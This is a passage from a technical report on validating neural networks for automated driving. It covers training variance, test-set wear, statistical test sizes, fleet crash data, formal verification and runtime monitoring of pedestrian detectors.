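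Measures of rare events vary much more from one training to the next than average errors do. In *PRISM* (2026), three trainings of one driving network gave an average path error of 1.17 metres at three seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The collision rate averaged 1.10 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.29, which is about three times as large relative to its mean. Results also vary widely when networks learn from few examples. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports standard deviations between 12 and 43 per cent of the mean detection score on eight small datasets. Results may also vary for groups of people who are rare in a large dataset. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites research by Ganesh and colleagues in which differences between groups varied substantially between trainings.

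Two networks with the same miss rate can miss different people. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a medical study, describes a rule of thumb that the share of cases on which two such networks disagree roughly equals their error rate. Suppose the rule holds for pedestrians, and two networks each miss 100 people in 10,000. They disagree on about 100 people, so they share about 50 misses and each has about 50 of its own. Installing both in the car would therefore only halve the misses. As defined in Define, q is the share of the first channel's misses that the second channel also misses. Here it would be about 0.5, which is 500 times the 0.001 in the first pedestrian example.

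Training each design only once therefore gives weak evidence about which has fewer collisions. In *MOVER* (2026), the researchers trained each version of a planning network once. One version had 18 collisions in 15,357 checks and another had 29, but the researchers decline to interpret the relative difference. Developers who repeat the training must keep the test data fixed. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for identifying driving styles, at first used one seed for both the training and the choice of test drives. When the researchers kept the test drives fixed, a gain of 1.16 units shrank to 0.07.

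It is sensible to train the final design several times and report how much the results vary for each safety-relevant condition. This variation shows whether the training method is dependable, but the one set of parameters that goes into the car still needs its own tests.

### Learning from failures

A trained network will fail on some of the validation data. The companies mainly fix this by adding more examples of the kind that failed and training again. If a detector misses people under umbrellas at dusk, for example, the developers record more scenes like that. They can also change the architecture or the hyperparameters.

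The new training examples should come from new drives. One sentence in the white paper can be read as an instruction to train the network on the validation images it got wrong. Testing on those images would then show only whether the network had memorised them.

Seed variation makes the loop look more successful than it is. Suppose the detector missed 30 people under umbrellas, and the developers retrain it and retest only those 30. By the rule of thumb above, it would detect about 15 of them even if the new recordings had no effect, and it would miss about 15 others it used to detect. Developers therefore have to retest the whole condition, preferably on new recordings. They also have to retest every other condition, since a change that improves detection at dusk can worsen it in the rain.

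The companies recommend testing the network early on recordings from the car's own sensors, because it may have been trained on data from a different camera. Developers can replay these recordings through the car's software or hardware to reproduce a failure without driving the route again.

### What a network inherits

Few developers start with random parameters. In transfer learning, they take a network trained for another purpose and continue its training on their own data. The companies warn that this "could negatively impact functional safety" and want developers to disclose and document any use of it. The adapted network must go through the same validation and testing as any other.

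The car's network may keep weaknesses from earlier training on data that the manufacturer never saw. *DIALER* (2026) illustrates what such weaknesses could look like. A general vision model, run on four video streams without retraining, classified 88.8 per cent of objects correctly, including 95.5 per cent of people and 98.4 per cent of cars, but only 66.8 per cent of bicycles and 53.8 per cent of trucks. The experiment does not show how much of the gap between classes came from the model's earlier training, or how much would remain after retraining on driving data.

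More direct evidence of inheritance comes from student-teacher compression, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Karjol and Hanna (2026), in *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, trained two small detectors of the same design on BDD100K, a set of driving images. One learned only from the labels, and 36.7 per cent of its detections were false. The other also learned from a large teacher, and 28.4 per cent of its detections were false, close to the teacher's 28.2 per cent. Both small detectors found 48 per cent of the labelled objects, while the teacher found 55 per cent, so the student inherited the teacher's lower rate of false detections but not its ability to find more objects.

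Here the student inherited something useful from the teacher, but it could presumably copy a teacher's blind spot in the same way. The benefit also depended on one hyperparameter, the weight of the labels in the loss. When Karjol and Hanna doubled that weight, the advantage in false detections disappeared, although the average score changed by less than one point.

A manufacturer could test for inherited weaknesses by training its detector from two different pretrained networks and comparing the misses in each class. It also needs to know what the pretraining data contained, because the test is no longer independent if that data included images from the test set.

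### Fitting the network into the car

Developers usually compress a trained network to meet the memory and time limits set in Define. Pruning removes parameters that seem unimportant. Quantisation stores numbers less precisely, often with 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves 256 possible values. If the parameters lie between −1 and 1, these values are 0.008 apart. A few large parameters can stretch the range to −8 to 8. The values are then 0.063 apart, and a parameter of 0.02 is rounded to zero.

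Karjol and Hanna found that the large detector lost 23.4 per cent of its average score when they reduced it to 8 bits, while the small ones lost less than 6 per cent. They attribute the difference to the wider spread of the large network's parameters. The student that learned from the teacher had only a modest average loss, but its errors shifted from false detections towards missed objects. False detections fell from 28.4 to 25.2 per cent of all its detections, while the share of labelled objects it found fell from 48.3 to 42.3 per cent. The extra misses matter more for a car with no attentive driver, although Karjol and Hanna emphasise the drop in false detections.

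Pruning can even raise a detector's average score. *Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) reports that three detectors gained 0.5 to 0.7 per cent on KITTI after losing 65 to 70 per cent of their parameters. Such gains are little evidence of how well the network detects rare classes. Among 10,000 labelled people, for example, 50 might use wheelchairs. If compression reduces the number of wheelchair users detected from 45 to 25, overall recall falls by only 0.2 percentage points, but the miss rate for wheelchair users rises from 10 to 50 per cent.

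Researchers have known of this pattern for years. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) reviews work by Hooker and colleagues in which pruned image classifiers kept their overall accuracy but got worse mainly on a few classes and unusual examples. *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS* (2025) reports a driving application in which networks that label road scenes performed satisfactorily after losing 60 or 70 per cent of their parameters. At 80 per cent, performance fell sharply, most of all for the rarest classes. Some of the damage may be avoidable. In small networks that detect computer intrusions, *Input-Layer Starvation* traces most of it to a pruning method that removed too much from the first layer.

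Compression can also make the old confidence threshold wrong. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes a network that predicts collisions from video. After the researchers pruned half of the units in some of its layers, its average accuracy over the two classes fell from 71 to 58 per cent at a threshold of 0.5. Choosing a new threshold on validation data raised it to 68 per cent. The pruned network still ranked dangerous scenes above harmless ones fairly well, but its scores had shifted.

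Developers therefore have to set the threshold again after compression and run the final tests on the compressed network, because that is the network the car will use.

### How a test set wears out

Each choice described so far gives developers a reason to look at the test results. If they then change the network and test it again on the same data, the results gradually stop measuring how it will perform on new data.

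A network that should fail the test can pass by chance. The invented KPI allows 5 misses in 100,000 encounters. If a network's true rate is 8 in 100,000, it still has a 19 per cent chance of 5 misses or fewer on a random test set of that size. If the developers train ten equally poor versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 88 per cent. Versions tested on the same data share some misses, so the real figure would be lower, but any version the developers selected for passing would have passed by chance, and its true miss rate would still be too high.

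Learning from individual test failures also makes the test set less reliable, because the test set then influences training even if none of its images enter the training data. A developer who sees that the network missed a man carrying a ladder will probably collect pictures of people with ladders. The network may then improve on ladders and on that test set, but not on the many unusual loads the test set lacks.

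Sharing locations between training and test data, the problem found in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, also inflates driving scores. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), two driving networks scored 6.0 and 3.8 points higher when their training data included drives at the test locations. Almost all of the first network's advantage came from those locations.

The companies set no limit on how often developers may use the test set. One of their artifacts, the "intermediate validation and testing report", implies testing before the design is final. The safest arrangement is to use the validation set for everyday decisions and have a separate team keep the test set sealed. Once developers have seen which individual test cases the network fails, the test set becomes validation data, and the next release needs to be tested on new recordings.

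### What the records allow an assessor to check

Develop and Evaluate produces six artifacts. One is the code and evaluation report for the observers that check the network while the car drives. The other five document the training:

| Artifact | What it should contain | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Refined labelled dataset | Every version of the data, with the reason for each addition | Whether new examples came from new drives, and whether test recordings entered the training set |
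| Chosen hyperparameters | Loss weights, learning rate, batch size, seeds | Whether the loss weights follow from the hazard analysis, and how many settings the developers tried |
| Training baseline | Parameters, settings and data for each training step | Whether a repeat of the training gives a similar network |
| Intermediate validation and test reports | Results for every version, by class and condition | How often the developers used the test set, and whether a later version got worse anywhere |
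| Compression record | Method, settings, and KPIs before and after | Whether the final tests used the compressed network and its new threshold |

None of these has an obvious place for the pretrained network, although the companies want developers to disclose it. The training baseline is the natural place to record it, since it should already contain the parameters training started from.

The list also doesn't specify how these records fit into a manufacturer's existing paperwork. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, criticise the white paper for not defining a precise set of work products or linking them to ISO 26262. They would put the training records into the documents the standard already requires, including those for managing changes and qualifying software tools. This makes sense for a supplier, because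 a new learning rate would then go through the same approval as a code change.

An assessor who wants to repeat the training needs more than the seed. *Auto-JEPA* (2026), which describes a driving network, reports which software libraries and processors received the seed, how the seed determined the order of the examples, and that the published scores come from one evaluation of one trained network. An assessor would also need the library versions and processor type, because these can affect the order in which numbers are added. Computers round the results of additions, so a different order can change the last digit, and many training steps can magnify the difference.

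Repeating the training exactly is therefore a demanding standard, and failing to meet it does not by itself show that the training was careless. A more practical check is to repeat the training and see whether the results for each condition fall within the spread the manufacturer reported. Repeated tests of the frozen network on recorded images should agree much more closely, because nothing is being trained.

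A fixed seed does not always make a simulated drive repeatable. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran the same scenario in the CARLA simulator five times with one seed, including twice with an identical command. The runs produced two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, where the simulator's physics diverged. For such tests, an assessor needs the results of every run as well as the seed.

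## What can testing and formal proof show about a trained network?

After training, the developers have a network with fixed parameters, a sealed test set and the target from Define of at most 5 missed encounters in 100,000. A test covers only a sample of encounters, so it can provide only statistical evidence that the network meets the target. A formal proof covers every input in a set, but only if someone can describe that set mathematically.

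### How many encounters without a miss?

Suppose the network's true miss rate is p and the test encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)^n. Developers want this chance to be at most 1 − C for a network at the limit, where C is the confidence level. Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.00005 and C = 0.95, n is about 59,900. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is approximately 3/p, or 60,000 encounters. At 99 per cent confidence, n rises to about 92,000.

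The 95 per cent means that a network exactly at the limit would pass the test by luck one time in twenty. The probability that a passing network meets the target also depends on how good such networks usually are, which the formula leaves out.

At 20 encounters an hour, 60,000 encounters take 3,000 hours of driving. But the invented KPI applies separately to day, night and rain, so each condition needs its own 60,000. If 13 per cent of encounters happen in rain, as in the earlier reweighting example, collecting enough of them would take about 23,000 hours of ordinary driving. Testing against the stricter target of 5 in 10 million, which applied when the second sensor often missed the same people as the camera, would take 6 million encounters.

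A single miss changes the result considerably. Developers then have to find the n at which a network at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of one miss or fewer, and so on for larger numbers:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | What that many misses in 60,000 would show | Chance that a network with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59,900 | At most 5.0 in 100,000 | 55% |
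| 1 | 94,900 | At most 7.9 in 100,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 125,900 | At most 10.5 in 100,000 | 87% |
| 3 | 155,100 | At most 12.9 in 100,000 | 93% |

The last column gives a reason not to plan the shortest possible test, since a network five times better than required would fail the zero-miss test almost half the time.

Developers have to choose the row before they start testing. Suppose they plan for zero misses, see one, and then extend the test to 94,900 encounters, hoping for no more. A network at the limit can now pass either with no misses in the original test or with one in the extended test, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. If the developers retrain the network to fix the miss, they have to restart the count from zero.

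### Why thirty frames are not thirty tests

A camera may record 30 frames of one pedestrian, and it is tempting to count each as a test. But the results are correlated, as they were for Pai's no-entry signs. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where N is the total number of frames, m the number per encounter, and ρ the correlation between the results of two frames from the same encounter. Take 1,000 encounters with 30 frames each and a correlation of 0.8. The denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the 30,000 frames are worth about 1,240 independent ones. Without any misses, a developer who ignored the correlation would report a miss rate of at most 1 frame in 10,000. The corrected limit is about 1 in 410.

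The formula is exact for the variance of an estimated rate but only approximate for a zero-miss bound. It also requires a value for ρ, which developers cannot estimate from a test without misses. They could instead raise the confidence threshold until the network misses more people, measure the correlation at that threshold, and assume that the same correlation holds for the rarer misses at the normal threshold.

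The simplest remedy is to count encounters instead of frames, since the target concerns encounters, but encounters from one drive still share the same rain, street lamps and dirty lens. If 60,000 encounters come from 2,000 drives, 30 from each, even a correlation of 0.1 between encounters in the same drive makes them equivalent to about 15,400 independent ones. Even with no misses, one could then show only a miss rate of at most 19 or 20 in 100,000, four times the target. The number of separate drives in a dataset specification therefore matters as much as the number of people.

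All these bounds also apply only to the population the encounters came from. Suppose the developers recorded the test set before electric scooters arrived. If scooter riders later make up 1 per cent of encounters and the network misses one in twenty of them, they add 50 misses per 100,000 encounters, ten times the whole allowance. More recordings from before the scooters arrived would not have revealed this.

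### What driverless fleets have shown

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same arithmetic to whole vehicles. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

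That is the best case. If the fleet's true rate is 20 per cent below the human rate, it would need to drive about 11 billion miles for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. For a 5 per cent improvement, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone.

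Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has since come close to the first figure by carrying passengers. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, one of them in August, and reports that Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them.

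The human figure counts deaths regardless of fault, so the two earlier deaths belong in the comparison. With two deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the human benchmark. The benchmark rate would give about three deaths over that distance. The fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers or somewhat less safe. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

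For less severe crashes there is much more data, and the difference is large:

| Crashes per million miles | Driverless Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo, to June 2026) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious enough to report to police (Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

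The last row comes from *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026). They read the descriptions of hundreds of crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They did this because operators of driverless vehicles had to report even trivial contacts, while human drivers leave many crashes unreported. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 per cent.

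The size of the benefit depends heavily on the human benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adjusts the police figures for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used unadjusted police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there by Waymo's method and 76 per cent fewer by Teoh and colleagues'. Because two such different methods both find fewer crashes, there is good evidence that the cars crash less often.

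The comparison excludes motorways, and its human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. About half the Waymo cars in the institute's crash sample were empty, so fewer people were at risk of injury. Waymo was the only operator with usable mileage figures, so the result may not hold for other companies' cars.

None of these rates measures how often a network misses pedestrians. At the hypothetical rate of 20 encounters an hour and an average speed of 25 mph, Waymo's fleet would have had about 217 million pedestrian encounters over its recorded mileage. A camera network that missed 5 in 100,000 would have missed nearly 11,000 people. Waymo counts 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, against 93 expected of human drivers. The network could have missed nearly 11,000 people without causing more crashes if another sensor detected nearly everyone it missed. The crash record would look much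 the same if the network had missed only a hundred people.

Some crashes have nothing to do with software. Understanding AI reviewed 45 serious Waymo crashes, and the one most clearly the car's fault resulted from a mechanical failure. A specific error can also persist in a fleet with a low crash rate. Waymo recalled its software in late 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the US road safety regulator then opened an inquiry into whether the recall update had worked, because most of the incidents came after it.

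Waymo's totals also combine every software version since driverless service began, so they support confidence in how the company develops and releases cars more than in the parameters now on the road. Waymo likewise uses its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and uses the crash record afterwards as a check.

### Testing the dangerous cases more often

Most encounters in ordinary driving are easy, so scenario-based testing saves time by repeating the difficult ones. Engineers describe a situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van at dusk, and then vary the speeds of the car and the child, the light, the child's clothing and the position of the van.

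Suppose this situation makes up 1 in 1,000 encounters, and the developers give it a tenth of the permitted misses. That share is 5 misses per million encounters overall, so the network may miss 5 in every 1,000 such children. By the zero-miss formula, about 600 tests without a miss would support this limit. Encountering 600 such children in traffic would take 600,000 encounters, or 30,000 hours.

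The saving depends on the estimate of 1 in 1,000. If the situation is really five times as common, the same test result means it could use up half the budget instead of a tenth. The 600 tests must also vary as real cases do, because repeats of the same scene count as a single test.

Two ISO standards organise this work for systems at level 3 and above. ISO 34502, *Road vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), covers limited-access highways and divides test cases among simulation, closed tracks and public roads. ISO 34505, a later standard in the same series, explains how to turn a scenario into test cases, each with inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. The criteria for judging test cases include the scenario's frequency, criticality and complexity. For the van scenario, frequency would determine the share of the miss budget, and criticality would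 be a reason to run it early.

Simulation makes it easy to test hundreds of variations of a scenario, but many simulators give the planner a list of objects directly. Such a test can show how the car reacts to a child it has detected, but it doesn't test the detector. To do that, the simulator has to produce images or lidar scans, and the results are only as reliable as that data is realistic.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. The network can miss a real child in two ways: it also misses the child in the matching simulation, or it detects the simulated child and misses the real one. So

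real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + share of cases detected only in simulation.

After 600 simulated tests without a failure, the first term is at most 0.5 per cent. To estimate the second, the developers repeat 100 of the cases on a track with a dummy and compare the results with the simulation. Even if every pair agrees, the second term could be as high as 3 per cent, six times the limit for this scenario. Lowering that bound to 0.5 per cent takes about 600 track tests, so the simulation would not reduce the amount of track testing needed.

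Developers can avoid this problem only by making further assumptions. They can pool comparisons from many scenarios, if they have reason to think the simulator is equally accurate in all of them. They can also compare something more informative than a hit or a miss, such as the distance at which the network first detects the child. Either way, the argument for the network then depends partly on the argument that the simulator is accurate.

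In November 2026, ISO published its first scheme for judging such arguments, ISO/PAS 34506. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it qualifies a virtual test environment at three levels: how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. For the van scenario, the performance level would presumably involve comparisons like those on the track. The usage level should reveal when a developer uses a simulator checked in daylight for tests at dusk.

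ISO/PAS 34506 supports a new UN regulation, UN R185, which requires manufacturers to combine evidence from simulation, tracks and roads and to show that their test environments are credible. Following the specification can help manufacturers meet these requirements but does not replace them. Wayve, a driving software company that contributed to the specification, wants it to develop further to cover the latest simulation methods. That reservation is significant if those methods include simulators that are themselves trained networks, because their errors are as hard to specify as a detector's.

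### What a proof about a network proves

Formal verification replaces sampling with mathematics. The usual property is local robustness. Take an image x in which the network detects a pedestrian, and let s be its score for that pedestrian, τ the detection threshold and ε a small change in brightness. The property is that

s(x′) > τ for every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε.

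Even for a tiny image there are far too many such x′ to test one by one. A verification tool calculates with ranges instead. Consider an invented network with two pixels, a and b, and two hidden units:

h_1 = max(0, a − b)
h_2 = max(0, a + b − 0.5)
s = h_1 + h_2 − 0.2

The network reports a pedestrian if s is above 0. For a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, s is 0.5. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and b between 0.3 and 0.5. Then h_1 is at least 0 and h_2 is at least 0.3, so s is at least 0.1. This proves that no change within the limit can make the network miss this pedestrian.

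The true minimum is 0.3, so the calculated minimum was too low. The calculation combined the lowest value of h_1, which requires a bright b, with the lowest value of h_2, which requires a dark b, and no image can have both. With a permitted change of 0.15, the same calculation gives a minimum of exactly 0, so the proof fails even though the true minimum is 0.2 and the property still holds.

Because a − b can now be negative or positive, a more precise tool treats the two cases separately. Each unit whose sign is undecided can double the number of cases. Forty such units can produce about a trillion cases, and a detector may have many thousands of these units. Good tools rule out most cases without examining them, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially for every known exact method.

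The number of parameters is a poor guide to whether a tool can verify a network, because the difficulty also depends on ε, the amount by which the input may change. A small network with a large ε can be harder to verify than a huge one with a tiny ε. In 2022, VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools, included an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of the problems for that classifier allowed only a single pixel to change.

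A successful proof covers only one image and its near neighbours. Developers can attempt a proof for every image in the test set and report that, say, 97 per cent of detections are robust. But like any other test result, that percentage depends on the sample size, the correlation between frames and the population sampled. The proofs, like the final tests, have to be done on the compressed network.

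Fog shows how small the neighbourhood is. A simple model of fog gives each pixel the brightness

t × J + (1 − t) × A,

where J is its brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, and t the share of light that gets through. On a scale from 0 to 1, take a dark coat at 0.1, fog at 0.8 and t = 0.5. The coat's brightness becomes 0.45, a change of 0.35. Robustness proofs typically allow changes of a few hundredths.

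Raising ε to 0.35 would not help. If the wall behind the coat has a brightness of 0.5, the permitted changes include setting both coat and wall to 0.3. The pedestrian would then be invisible, so no detector could or should satisfy the property at that ε.

A better approach is to let the tool vary only t in the fog formula. It can then try to prove that the network detects this pedestrian for every t from 0.5 to 1. A proof would cover only the fog the formula describes, but real fog also scatters headlights and hides distant things more than near ones. The haze filter in the stop-sign example has the same limitation.

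No formula specifies which images show an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a type not yet invented, so a verification tool has no property to prove about those images.

Proofs are more valuable for networks with a few measured inputs. For example, if a network estimates a car battery's charge from only voltage, current and temperature, engineers can state the full range of each input and may be able to prove that, across those ranges, the estimate never jumps or leaves its permitted limits. For a pedestrian detector, the realistic uses are limited to finding images on which a detection is fragile and giving a guarantee against attacks that change each pixel only slightly.

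### From the test set to the whole operating domain

Neither sampling nor proof covers the parts of the operational design domain (ODD) that the test data leave out. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, write that test results are hard to extend to the whole domain because the data may be biased or unbalanced, and critical situations may be rare or absent.

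One proposed method for finding failures is adapted from ordinary software testing. Developers pick a measure of data quality, such as coverage of combinations of weather and lighting, and add images until the data meets the target for that measure. Then they test the network again. If its performance drops, the new images have exposed a weakness and are worth keeping. The developers repeat this with other measures, such as resistance to noise, because each tends to reveal a different kind of defect.

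Sahu and Carlan tried the process on a stop-sign recogniser and on a network that marks railway tracks in images. Both performed worse on the enlarged test sets, so the additions revealed weaknesses that tests on the original data had not shown.

This makes a test set more demanding, but developers cannot use that set to estimate the miss rate for the safety case. Images that they keep because the network fails on them are no longer a random sample, so the zero-miss formula does not apply. A manufacturer needs a separate test set that represents conditions on the road, in addition to the one for finding failures.

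Statistics offers a rough estimate of how much the representative set leaves out. The Good–Turing method sorts encounters into kinds and counts the kinds that occur exactly once. The chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind is then approximately

u = (kinds seen exactly once) / (encounters recorded).

If 30 kinds appear only once among 60,000 encounters, u is 5 in 10,000. If the network misses one in ten of these unfamiliar encounters, those misses alone would use up the whole allowance of 5 in 100,000. Like coverage, the estimate depends on which kinds people thought to list. It also assumes that the mix of traffic stays the same.

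Sahu and Carlan accept that many inputs will remain untested, with no guarantee about how the network will behave on them. They would therefore add a monitor that recognises such inputs during operation and restricts the network's output. The network's failures on inputs that pass the monitor could serve as a measure of the remaining risk.

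## What can supervise the network while the car is driving?

A monitor of the kind Sahu and Carlan propose does a different job from the supervision in "supervised learning". The labels that supply the right answers in training aren't available on the road, so a monitor has to infer mistakes from other signs, such as a physically implausible bounding box, an image unlike the training data, unusual activity inside the network, or a conflicting reading from a second sensor.

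The white paper covers supervision during driving in the architecture half of Specify. Under Deploy and Monitor, the companies list four weaknesses that explain why the network cannot be relied on to report its own mistakes.

| Weakness of a trained network | Check the companies propose |
|---|---|
| It gives an answer for any input, including things absent from its training data | Look for new objects, behaviour or traffic rules |
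| It learned from labels that express no doubt, so it tends to be confident in unclear situations | The same check, plus a search for bias across the fleet |
| It may rely on features that have nothing to do with the object | Run observers on its output and internal state |
| Its performance can change after a small shift in the input | Compare the input with the training data |

The companies give no detection or false-alarm rates for these checks, so the evidence comes from later experiments.

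### Rules for what the network may report

A plausibility check compares the network's output with physical limits. At 10 images a second, a "pedestrian" whose box moves 3 metres between two images would be travelling at 108 km/h, so either the detection or the tracking is wrong. Ordinary code can apply such rules, including Salay and Czarnecki's limit on a pedestrian's height. It can also check whether detections are consistent over time. A person standing 20 metres ahead cannot leave the scene in a tenth of a second, so if the box disappears, the network has probably failed to detect the person.

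Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a rule of this second type in the CARLA driving simulator. The rule required any object classed as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. Their framework, FAME, expresses a safety requirement as a formula with explicit time limits and generates a monitoring program from it. They applied the rule to YOLOv4, a widely used camera detector, in 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians.

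The detector failed the requirement in 31 runs of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those runs. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios and needed less than a thousandth of the detector's processor time. In one run, glare blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a pedestrian in 12 consecutive images. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby had vanished without leaving the monitored area.

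The samples are small. Catching 29 of 31 is compatible with a true detection rate between 79 and 99 per cent. Yang and Wang calculate that no false alarms in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3.6 per cent per run. If each run lasted a minute, that upper limit would mean about two false alarms an hour.

The test also favoured the monitor, because it defined a failure as detector output that broke the rule the monitor enforces. That rule applies only to objects classed as pedestrians, so the monitor missed the other two failures, in which the detector had confidently given the pedestrian another label, such as "statue". Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be classed as a statue. A simulator can apply this rule because it has the true label, but a car on the road lacks that label and would need a second source of perception.

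A saliency check examines why the network detected a pedestrian. Software calculates how much the pedestrian score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then compares the influence of pixels inside the detection box with that of pixels outside it. If most of the influence comes from a zebra crossing, the network may have learned that people appear at crossings. The companies list this check among the observers, but Sämann and colleagues place saliency maps among the offline tests, for a human expert to read. An expert might find that the network relies on only part of the body and would miss a person when that part is hidden. Offline use seems the better choice, since the check needs a detection to explain and so can't reveal a pedestrian the network has missed while the car is driving.

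### Images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection compares the current image with those used in training. In one common method, developers run the training images through the network and store a summary of its internal activity for each. On the road, a program summarises the network's activity for the new image in the same way and measures how far this summary is from the nearest stored ones. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the program raises an alarm.

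*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes single unusual inputs from shifts that appear only across many inputs. An overturned lorry is a single unusual input. When people start wearing winter coats, each image may look normal even though the average has changed, so a monitor also has to keep statistics over many images.

*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) uses the trade-off between risk and coverage to choose the monitor's threshold. Coverage is the share of images that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error rate on those images. A stricter threshold should lower both. Safety engineers can then see how much availability they must give up to reach a required error rate.

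The weakness of these methods is that they detect unfamiliar images, which are not necessarily the ones the network gets wrong. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three such methods on a detector that looks for people in everyday photographs. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image in which the detector missed someone gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen image in which it found everyone. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. On familiar kinds of photographs, the methods scored 52 to 54 per cent. On unfamiliar kinds, such as sketches and bad weather, two of the three scored 66 and 69 per cent.

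The result makes sense, because a detector can miss a small or half-hidden person in an ordinary street. Out-of-distribution detection may help when a new kind of object, such as the first electric scooter, appears on the road, but it is little use against misses in ordinary scenes.

### What an uncertainty estimate measures

The white paper separates two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world. For example, a dim shape in fog may be a person or a post, and more training data would not resolve which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model and could shrink with more data or a different training strategy. The companies suggest passing aleatoric uncertainty to the driving function, which could slow the car down, and using epistemic uncertainty to decide what data to collect.

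One score cannot separate the two, but several can. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in the network. Developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image several times, each time with different units missing. An ensemble does something similar with several separately trained networks. Suppose five runs give these pedestrian scores:

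| Object | Five scores | Mean | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim shape in fog | 0.58, 0.62, 0.60, 0.61, 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.2398 | 0.0002 |
| Scooter rider | 0.95, 0.20, 0.90, 0.10, 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.103 | 0.137 |

The split follows from

m × (1 − m) = average of p_i × (1 − p_i) + variance of p_i,

where p_i are the scores and m is their mean. The left side is 0.24 for both objects. For the shape in fog, nearly all of it is in the first term on the right, the aleatoric part. For the scooter rider, more than half is in the variance, because the runs disagree.

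If all five runs had scored the rider at 0.02, the variance would be zero and the estimate would show almost no uncertainty. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the score is correct when they all share the same training data.

Both methods are harder to use for object detection, because software must first work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) tested dropout with six runs and ensembles of six networks on the nuScenes recordings. It measured calibration error, the average gap between the confidence of the detections and the share that were correct. Both methods had slightly higher error than the detector's own scores. Ensembles also cut the camera detector's average precision from 38 to 33. In crowded scenes, the software often merged the boxes of neighbouring objects.

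Correcting the confidence scores after training worked much better. Developers fit a curve for each class that maps the confidence score to the share of detections that are correct. They fit it on recordings that were not used for training. Beemelmanns and colleagues also tested a version that adjusts the curve when the network's internal representation of an object is unlike those in the training data. They repeated the measurement on recordings with ten kinds of artificial corruption, such as snow.

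| Calibration error, in percentage points | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Corrected for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Corrected and adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

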